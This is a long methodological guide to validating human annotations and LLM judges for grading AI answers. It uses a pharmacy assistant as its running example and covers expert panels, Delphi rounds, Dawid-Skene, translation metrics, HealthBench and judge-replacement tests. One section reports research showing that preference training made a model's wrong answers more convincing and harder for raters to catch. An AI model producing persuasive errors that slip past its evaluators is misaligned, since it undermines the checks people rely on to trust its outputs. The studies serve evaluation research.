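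Grouping the summaries by article gave a different result. The crowdworkers' scores produced 0.11 to 0.16, whereas random scores would produce 99/1,599, or 0.062. The crowdworkers were therefore responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Narayanan doesn't identify it, but it could be how interesting or easy to follow the story was. Even if the crowdworkers' scores are reliable, they are of no use for finding out which system writes the best summaries.

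The variance test shows only that the experts' scores differ between systems. It doesn't show that quality causes the differences, so the experts could still be wrong. Summary length has an η² by system of 0.34, as high as the experts' highest figure, so a program that only counted words would also pass. The panels also followed different procedures, so the study can't show whether expertise caused the gap. Narayanan concludes only that the panels aren't interchangeable, and warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work.

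SummEval reported in 2021 that its two panels' averages were uncorrelated, and it used the experts' scores from then on. A researcher who writes only that a judge "agrees with humans" on SummEval hasn't said which panel it agrees with. Some papers also omit or change the definition of the quality being rated. Chehbouni and colleagues compared papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval's fluency ratings, and found that one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another gave it a definition of its own. Most datasets don't allow a comparison of panels. Narayanan examined 13 that researchers use to validate judges, including JudgeBench, and only SummEval had what the item-by-item test requires.

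### The errors that overall scores miss

Three years earlier, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what a single quality score captures. Crowdworkers rated 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A separate group checked the same texts for ten types of error, and the researchers estimated how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were too rare in these texts to show whether people care about them.

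The error checks were also flawed. The researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt, which should lose marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy. Annotators marked these answers down for both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence the individual grades. If so, the pharmacy chain can't assume that the four questions on its form give it four separate measurements.

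For a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 more texts. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

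| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Even if every error they reported was real, they found only about 57% of the errors in cautious texts and 9% of those in assertive ones. Complexity mattered less, with crowdworkers reporting errors in 5.1% of simple texts and 4.4% of complex ones, compared with the researchers' 25.0% and 18.6%. Yet in the first experiment, the crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64), perhaps because they overlooked the same ones.

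The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked 300 texts, about 60 in each of five styles. They also admit that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But their percentages differ greatly from the crowdworkers' in every style, so the evidence that crowdworkers missed factual errors is stronger than the evidence about how much an assertive tone contributed.

Later findings on style are mixed. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judging sentence by sentence agreed equally often with a human annotator and an AI annotator. When asked which they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI and 23% the human. The researchers attribute this preference to the AI's style and structure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench using only the surface form of the answers,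 compared with about half by guessing.

On the other hand, *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot medical advice, found that whether the chatbot phrased its advice confidently or tentatively had little effect on users, who mostly thought it sounded confident either way. They still missed some inaccurate advice, particularly about conditions that were ambiguous or seemed low-risk. A question about taking ibuprofen for a headache probably seems low-risk to most customers.

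### Explanations and citations

An annotator who doesn't know whether an answer is right may look at the reasons it gives. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's justifications let readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call "error verifiability". Nineteen students judged answers to competition-level math problems drawn from a set of 40. Each student saw eight answers with the model's justification and eight without. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is only four judgments out of about 150 per condition, so the justifications may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

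For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with LLM raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (kappa of about 0.5). They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the rater's accuracy across the four groups, weighting each group equally. If 90% of the answers are right, a rater that accepts every answer will be 90% accurate overall but score 50% on this measure.

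The researchers then followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. When its developers trained it on preference data, its accuracy on grade-school math rose from 66% to 82%, but its wrong answers became more convincing. Of the wrong answers that fooled raters when shown without a justification, the share that raters caught after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%. The drop was smaller on most other tests. Wrong answers from the strongest models were often even harder to catch, but each test had only 200 questions, so some of these results rest on few wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 96% of the grade-school problems right, which leaves about eight wrong answers.

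Adding information from outside the answer raised verifiability on a general-knowledge test by 0.05 to 0.09. The information came from a stronger model, which checked each claim and added notes about errors. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style produced smaller and less consistent gains.

Citations are supposed to point readers to outside information, but they can also make an answer look trustworthy to someone who never opens them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) estimated how an answer's chance of being chosen changed with its citations, controlling for its length and content. They analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between cited answers to scientific questions, and another 169 choices made by annotators with PhD-level training.

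In the larger dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 11.7 points higher and 6.5 points lower. Citations that didn't match the reference list were also associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning there. These correlations don't prove that the citations influenced anyone's choices. The analysis also didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, which is what a reader most needs to know.

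Hou and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into some answers' reference lists and showed the answers to four LLM judges that couldn't open the sources. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong papers, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. Incorrect past years reduced it more than impossible future ones, which is odd if the judges were checking whether the citations were valid.

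### A procedure for testing labels

The pharmacy chain can use these methods before it trains or tests anything on its labels. It should start by defining the property precisely enough to settle the hard cases it can foresee. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), researchers wanted to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts. It therefore counted a teammate's mistake against the agent that reported it. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the problem, so a better grader would not have fixed it. The chain similarly has to decide whether leaving out the kidney risk makes an answer incorrect or only incomplete.

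The chain then needs an outside measure for at least part of the property. For factual correctness, annotators can record the source behind each verdict, as in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). Two new annotators relabeled 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all the labels agreed for 94% of the claims. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the passages, but not that the passages are accurate. The chain should therefore specify acceptable sources, such as clinical trials and official drug information, and have a second pharmacist search independently for some claims.

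The next step in the chain is to plant known errors. Chen and colleagues point out that a valid grader's verdict should change when an edit changes the property being graded, and stay the same when it doesn't. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. With cutoffs chosen to keep the judges steady under cosmetic edits, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same when the format, register or word order changed. But only 31.9% changed when the claim became stronger or broader, and only 21% changed when a hedge such as "may" was removed. A judge that always returned the same verdict would get a perfect score on the cosmetic edits, so both rates are needed to assess a judge.

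The edits also need checking. Chen and colleagues had three people judge whether each edit changed what the sentence claimed, and excluded types of edit on which the three agreed less than 75% of the time. This removed two types of supposedly harmless padding. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known," which add a claim to the sentence.

Three other studies suggest what to plant and count:

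- **Small errors as well as obvious ones.** In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), garbled text and changed occupations got past two LLM judges at most 10% of the time, but minor changes of fact got through 52% to 88% of the time. The acceptance rule deliberately tolerated some of these changes.
- **Omissions.** *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.
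- **False alarms.** Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted absurd phrases and other errors in academic papers. The model they tested also reported absurdities that weren't in any paper, including a "telepathic squirrel."

Finally, the chain should have two panels, each with a different kind of annotator, label the same answers separately. It should keep both sets of labels and report which panel it used for each result. Differences between annotators can matter even when a task has right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators' attitudes toward AI influenced how they handled AI-suggested labels on an objective task, and paying them for performance made little difference.

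If the panels disagree, the outside measure and the planted errors can help show which panel is measuring the property. The chain can also use Narayanan's variance test by having several versions of the assistant answer the same 100 questions. If customers' clarity scores vary by question but not by version, the scores won't help much in choosing a version.

### Applying the procedure to correctness and clarity

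For these two properties, the chain's tests might look like this:

| | Factual correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Outside measure | Clinical trials and official drug information | Questions about what the answer tells the customer to do |
| Planted fault | "Can raise blood pressure" becomes "can lower blood pressure" | The main warning moves into a long sentence full of medical terms |
| Harmless edit | A different greeting | A different but equally familiar word |
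| Two panels | Pharmacists and customers | Customers who take blood pressure tablets and customers who don't |

To test for the problem that Hosking and colleagues found, the chain can plant the same factual error in a warm version and a blunt version of each answer. If customers catch the error in 60% of the blunt versions and 30% of the warm ones, tone is affecting their correctness labels.

Suppose pharmacists do better, catching 18 of 20 planted errors and wrongly flagging 2 of 20 harmless edits. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the share of errors they catch runs from about 70% to 97%. Even if 90% and 10% are the true rates, their flags will be less reliable in ordinary use than in a test where half the answers contain errors. If 50 of 1,000 real answers contain an error, the pharmacists will flag about 45 of them, along with about 95 of the 950 correct answers. Only about a third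 of the flagged answers will be wrong, so a second pharmacist should check each flag before it becomes a label.

To check ratings of clarity, the chain can follow *ReLay* (2026), in which readers of plain-language summaries gave nine ratings and answered five comprehension questions, some of which tested more than recall. Choosing the questions also requires human judgment, and the question pickers' selections overlapped by only 41% until they discussed their differences. The chain could choose questions that matter for the customer's next step, such as whether the assistant advised them to speak to a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen.

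These questions should test whether customers understood the answer, not whether the answer is true. A customer who reads answer A and reports that ibuprofen is fine has understood it, even if the answer is wrong. Marking that customer wrong would mix the answer's correctness into its clarity grade.

### What can be done for appropriateness

There is no outside measure of appropriateness as a whole, but researchers can still check the factual beliefs behind a verdict, such as an annotator's belief that a drug interaction is harmless.

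Chehbouni and colleagues list seven aspects of validity from earlier work on measurement, and several can be checked without a known correct answer. Content validity is whether the grading form covers everything relevant, such as the dangers of falsely reassuring someone and of frightening them away from treatment. Discriminant validity is whether the grade is distinct from measures of other properties. If appropriateness scores almost always match warmth scores, annotators may be grading warmth under both names. Predictive validity is whether the scores are related to later events that should depend on the property, such as complaints or urgent calls to a pharmacist. A grade that fails these checks needs revising, but passing them doesn't rule out a poor standard.

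Verdicts would be easier to dispute if annotators recorded more detail about them. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether LLM judges notice cultural errors. Native speakers from four countries marked the offending words, explained the problem and rated its seriousness. Other annotators then reviewed each error, and the final dataset includes only those that every human reviewer accepted. *BenchPreS* (2026) likewise kept only cases where all three annotators agreed on whether following a user's stated preference would be appropriate. It dropped cases such as unusual formatting in formal messages, which some people find readable and others improper.

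Unanimous cases would suit the chain's planted tests. For example, annotators who approve an answer that tells customers to exceed the maximum dose have probably misunderstood the task or stopped reading. But a dataset of only unanimous cases would leave out the answers that divide careful people, where the chain most needs a policy. The chain should keep those answers in a separate set with the annotators' reasons, and record "seven of ten pharmacists rejected this answer" instead of "inappropriate." Chen and colleagues decided in advance to report a category as not measurable if people couldn't agree on which edits changed the property. The chain could likewise publish no appropriateness score for types of question on which its annotators remain divided.

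## Setting up an expert panel

The pharmacy chain relies on pharmacists to check its facts, so it has to decide which pharmacists to ask and what to do when they disagree. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the expertise the question needs. Spotting a drug interaction takes pharmacy training, but knowing what confuses a customer doesn't.
2. Select people on evidence other than agreement with the labels the chain hopes to get, such as a license, relevant experience and a test with planted errors. Taking the test's answers from drug references reduces the circularity of choosing good judges.
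3. Collect ratings and written reasons from each member separately.
4. Show every member the others' reasons, without names.
5. Have everyone rate again.
6. Settle what remains by a rule chosen in advance, such as looking up the disputed fact or taking a vote.
7. Keep the dissent on record along with both rounds of ratings, so that later users can tell a 5–0 verdict from a 3–2 verdict and see how many people changed their minds.

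### What a second round adds

Steps 3 to 5 come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine experts' forecasts. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and members answer again, often for several rounds. This spreads knowledge that only one member had. For example, a pharmacist might point out that ibuprofen is especially risky for the kidneys of people who take both an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, two common kinds of blood pressure tablet. Members who had overlooked this can correct their ratings, and they are less likely to defer to a senior colleague because they don't know who raised the point.

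But members may also change their ratings just because they are outnumbered. Suppose three pharmacists independently judge whether answers are harmful, and each is right 70% of the time. Any two of them agree on 58% of the answers, and the majority is right on 78%. If every lone dissenter joins the other two in the second round, agreement rises to 100%, but the majority's verdicts stay the same and are still right on only 78%. Averaged scores can become less accurate. If an answer deserves a 2 and the pharmacists give it 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, but it rises to 5 if the first pharmacist changes the 2 to match the others.

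The expert ratings in the summarization dataset SummEval show how hard it is to tell whether experts who come to agree have learned or conformed. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) used three experts who had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 after the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 after the second.

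In the second round, if two experts' scores were within 1 point of each other and the third expert's score was more than 2 points from either of them, the third expert had to recheck it. With scores of 1, 4 and 5, for example, only the expert who gave the 1 had to reconsider, even if that expert was the only one to have noticed a false statement. When the scores were far apart but didn't fit this pattern, all three experts looked again. The experts could see one another's first scores and discussed contested cases when necessary. The version of alpha that Fabbri and colleagues used squares the distance between scores, so a 3-point gap counts nine times as much as a 1-point gap, and closing only the widest gaps raises alpha sharply.

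Fabbri and colleagues warned that the procedure could pull scores toward the first round's average and encouraged the experts to stay critical. Some changes probably corrected obvious mistakes, as the round was partly meant to do. But the rise to 0.71 would look much the same if the experts had mostly just moved their scores toward that average. The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which Fabbri and colleagues suggest are more subjective.

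Similar increases are common. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three people rated summaries of product reviews, and their average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the second round. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), it rose from 0.70 to 0.86, partly because more detailed guidelines helped people judge relevance in the same way. *OpinSummEval* (2023) used a helpful safeguard against "false agreement": annotators could discuss the guidelines between rounds, but not which score to give a particular summary. However, the researchers sent any batch with a kappa below 0.61 back for another round, so annotators still had to agree before they could finish.

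The pharmacy chain can include planted errors in both rounds. If agreement rises and the panel also catches more of these errors, the discussion is helping. If only agreement rises, the pharmacists may be conforming. Asking everyone who changes a rating what persuaded them would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The case for a panel rests largely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

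- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 31%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 17%

If five experts choose independently between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 11 such experts, it is right 92% of the time. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25%. A larger panel makes the result worse when its members tend to be wrong, as they might be if they all learned outdated advice about a drug.

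Shared training also weakens the benefit when experts are usually right. Suppose that on half of the questions, all five experts apply the same textbook rule and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently. The majority is then right on 77% of all questions (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84%), and adding experts with the same training could not raise this above 85%. Yet any two experts now agree on 79% of questions instead of 58%, so the chain would see better agreement even though the panel's verdicts are less accurate. The chain can limit the problem by recruiting pharmacists who trained in different places and work in different settings, such as hospitals and local pharmacies.

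### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority vote ignores differences in the experts' accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's accuracy when nobody knows the correct labels. Suppose three pharmacists have each labeled the same few hundred answers as harmful or harmless. The method works as follows:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being harmful, equal to its share of "harmful" votes. With two votes out of three, this is 67%.
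2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each pharmacist recognizes harmful answers and how often they recognize harmless ones. An answer at 67% counts as two-thirds of a harmful answer and one-third of a harmless one. Estimate the overall share of harmful answers in the same way.
3. Recalculate each answer's probability from these estimates, so that more accurate pharmacists have more influence.
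4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each pharmacist is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers. Two pharmacists with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to this equation:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Three pharmacists form three pairs, and each pair's agreement rate gives one equation, which is enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the answers, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming that all three pharmacists do better than chance. If half of all answers are harmful, and the best pharmacist calls one harmful while the other two call it harmless, the probability that it is harmful is 49%. A majority vote would label the answer harmless, even though the case is nearly a tie.

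The method assumes that each answer has one correct label, that each pharmacist's error rates are the same for easy and hard answers, and that the pharmacists are mostly right. Without the last assumption, swapping all the labels would fit the data equally well. The method also assumes that the pharmacists make their errors independently. Suppose all three are 70% accurate, but two of them trained together and always give the same answer. Each of those two agrees with the third pharmacist 58% of the time. Solving the same equations gives an accuracy of 100% for the pair and 58% for the third. The chain should therefore compare the estimates with each pharmacist's results on planted errors, where it knows the correct answers.

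### Professional translators

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, ranks translation systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2020. They recruited six translators for each language pair, all native speakers of the target language with training in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking translation errors.

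Three of the six translators rated each segment of text, and the groups of three rotated through all 20 possible combinations. They scored ten versions, including human translations, without knowing where each came from. They marked up to five errors per segment and gave each error a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor error for 1, a minor punctuation error for 0.1 and a completely garbled segment for 25. Each segment's final score was the average of the three translators' totals.

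Agreement was moderate. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Some translators were also stricter than others. In the Chinese panel, the most lenient deducted 29% fewer points than average and the strictest 26% more. This didn't favor any system, because each translator scored all ten versions of a document. Freitag and colleagues suggest that larger panels could correct for such differences with a statistical model of the annotators, as the Dawid-Skene method does.

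The panel changed the rankings substantially. In the original WMT ratings, one human translation into German, a deliberately free paraphrase, came last out of ten. The professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the old and new rankings were negatively correlated.

To test whether the translators or the error scheme caused this, Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals and a group of crowdworkers rate translations on the same simple 0-to-6 scale. These professionals also ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers didn't. Expertise seems to have mattered more than the rating method, although each segment had three professional ratings and only one from a crowdworker.

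The panel couldn't determine how much each error should count. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it kept the rankings stable while still separating the systems. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer four minor errors to one major one.

WMT now mostly uses a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categories, and then give a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two language pairs, which kept MQM. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned an ESA-based evaluation in which annotators would compare translations and rate all submitted systems except obvious outliers. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in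 that campaign, none with a category. Some researchers still use MQM. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two professionals independently marked each translation, following guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) tested side-by-side rating with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two translators' scores from 20 to 17 points. But when the same translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores still differed by about 10 points in either layout. Much of the gap between experts may therefore come from inconsistent scoring rather than lasting disagreement. Two AI systems also scored slightly higher than the human translation (83.2 and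 82.6, compared with 81.3), unlike in the 2021 study.

A panel of professionals also needs enough time to work carefully. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) chose 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews, and had them reassess English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign. These translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for the original annotators, and marked 4.66 errors per segment instead of 0.65. They caught 90% of the errors the original annotators had marked, while the original annotators had caught only 21% of the errors the translators marked. In the new ratings, the human translation came first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two AI systems.

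The extra errors could partly reflect stricter standards. The new panel also had a different form, more time and double the hourly pay of the study's comparison group, so the study can't show which mattered most. The form was probably not the main cause, because the comparison group of in-house evaluators marked 3.34 errors per segment using nearly the same form as WMT. Popov and colleagues admit that nobody can measure annotation quality objectively. Most of them work for Yandex, which had a system in the ranking, though it finished near the middle.

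### Physicians in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how AI systems respond in 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote the criteria for grading the answers. The benchmark gave developers a standard based on realistic conversations and showed that models with good average scores could be unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

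To check the grading, physicians marked whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these marks, which 186 of the physicians had made on 29,511 cases. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of the cases, but chance alone would produce about 65% agreement because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36. Nearly all the cases had only two graders, so a majority vote could not settle most disagreements.

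Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between criteria another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but in only 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a medical question without a settled answer. That second rate is almost the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%), which may be because physicians can agree that an answer should say the question is unsettled. Still, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the rest came from individual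 physicians grading inconsistently.

Physicians disagreed most in the two areas where the survey calls models unreliable. They disagreed in 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Some of the apparent failures in these areas may therefore depend on which physician did the grading.

The pharmacy customer's question has the same gap, since it doesn't say which blood pressure tablets they take. One pharmacist may picture a low-risk customer, while another pictures someone with weak kidneys. The chain can give the panel the original question and several versions that name the tablets, and ask whether each answer is right for that customer. For the original, it can ask separately whether the assistant should have requested the missing information.

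### Professionals in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared AI systems with experienced workers on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or designing a presentation. OpenAI, which ran the study, required the experts who created the tasks to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training program and a quiz. OpenAI recruited additional experts to grade the results.

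Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Blinding affects the quality of these judgments, and it was imperfect because the models' writing styles could identify them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

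Experts scored 71% on a measure of agreement that gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would score 56%, so the agreement is more modest than it sounds. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct for chance, arguing that measures such as kappa suit these ordered grades less well.

The panel let developers measure models on professional work that has no single correct answer. In the 2025 results, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts' written reasons also showed why models lost, which a win rate alone couldn't have done. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions.

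But a single ranking combines accuracy with structure, style and appearance. When two accountants disagree about a spreadsheet, one may have found a wrong total while the other preferred the layout. Checking the spreadsheet can show whether the total is wrong, but accounting experience doesn't determine how much good formatting should make up for a small error. The pharmacy chain's four separate grades avoid this problem.

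### Where expertise helps the pharmacy chain

Pharmacists are more likely than customers to be right about whether an answer is factually correct, because their training and reference works help them find the correct answer. Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid-Skene method suit this kind of question, provided the pharmacists' errors are reasonably independent.

Expertise can make it harder to judge clarity. A pharmacist who uses the word "diuretic" every day may not notice that customers don't understand it. A professional editor can suggest a simpler wording, and pharmacists can say whether it is still accurate, but customers' answers to comprehension questions show whether it is clear.

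Experts have even less authority on what users prefer, since they can only predict it. Five market researchers can agree on what customers prefer and still be wrong.

Pharmacists are experts on only part of what makes an answer appropriate. They know more than customers about how likely a kidney injury is, how serious it would be and what their profession's rules require, but they have no similar advantage in deciding how much risk is acceptable. If all five pharmacists reject answer A, they may be agreeing about the danger, about how cautious the chain should be, or both. The chain should therefore ask them to estimate the risk first, then ask separately whether it is acceptable. Their risk estimates are expert evidence, but their answers about acceptability show only what five pharmacists would accept, and customers who take the tablets may reasonably choose differently.

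## Validating and calibrating reward models and LLM judges

The pharmacy chain's pharmacists can label a few hundred answers, but its assistant may write thousands a day, so the chain wants an automatic grader to label most of them. It first needs to know how closely the grader matches the panel and how much the grader's mistakes distort the reported totals.

### Testing a grader on held-out answers

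A sound test has seven steps:

1. Name the property and the panel that sets the standard for it, because a grader can match one panel and not another.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers the grader will face, and keep it out of training and prompt writing.
3. Have at least three panel members label each answer separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Run the grader on the same answers under the same instructions, with some repeats and some comparisons in reverse order.
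5. Compare the grader's agreement with panel members to their agreement with one another, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance.
6. Report contested answers, on which the panel split, separately from the rest.
7. Accept or reject the grader by a rule set before anyone sees the results.

Suppose three pharmacists each label the same 300 answers as correct or incorrect. They are unanimous on 210 and split two to one on 90. An LLM judge matches 200 of the unanimous verdicts and 54 of the majority verdicts on the split answers, so it agrees with the majority 85% of the time. Pairs of pharmacists agree 80% of the time on average. The fair comparison with that 80% is the judge's average agreement with a single pharmacist, which is 83%. Using the 85% figure would overstate the judge's advantage, because a majority of three is more stable than one pharmacist's verdict.

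The separate results are more informative. On the split answers, the judge agrees with the majority 60% of the time, which is little better than chance. The ten unanimous verdicts it contradicts are worth checking against a drug reference, because either the judge is wrong or all three pharmacists made the same mistake.

Validation results should also be reported separately for each property. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply, so an average would describe hardly any of them. Kim also criticizes the usual practice of testing a judge on whatever labeled examples are available, then discarding the human labels once agreement passes some threshold.

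This kind of test establishes what Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity, where researchers trust a new measure because it correlates with one they have already validated. Researchers therefore have to check the human labels first, and the test can't replace those checks.

### When a judge can stand in for an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use, which can't be determined from an agreement figure. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that all of them have labeled. The tester sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether that person's label or the judge's agrees better with the remaining annotators' labels, then repeats this for each of the other annotators.

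With three pharmacists and 100 answers, the judge might agree with the second and third pharmacists better than the first does on 15 answers, worse on 10, and equally well on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 90% of answers and the first pharmacist on 85%. This 5-point lead could easily be luck (p = 0.16). But a judge is much cheaper than a pharmacist, so Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the human's score. An allowance of 10 points increases the lead to 15, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.002), so the judge wins against this pharmacist. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

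The allowance decides the outcome in this example, so the chain should choose it in advance and keep it small for medical questions. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring more wins where the stakes are high. They tried six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. That is encouraging, but a team choosing among so many combinations should confirm its choice on fresh items.

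Many datasets can't meet the requirement that the same people label every item. Crowdworkers often stop after a few tasks, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) published an extension, *ALTRA-TEST*, that needs only three or more labels per item, from anyone. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of items from the sample, with repeats allowed.
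2. Draw three human labels for each item.
3. Make a second version of the panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and compare them.
5. Repeat a few hundred times.

The judge passes if, in about 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a small margin below the human panel's. The default margin is 10% of the human panel's disagreement. If the pharmacists' alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha has to be at least 0.34.

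Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated annotators whose accuracy they controlled. It accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the humans when given 100 items, and 98% when given 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. They also tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each judge's best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed the test on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, the humans' alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

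One image dataset had independently established labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A judge that guesses can still pass the test when human labels are nearly random, because replacing one random label with another does no harm. In simulations, guessing judges began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass for the whole panel while matching some of its members poorly. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four judges passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

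### When more than one label is reasonable

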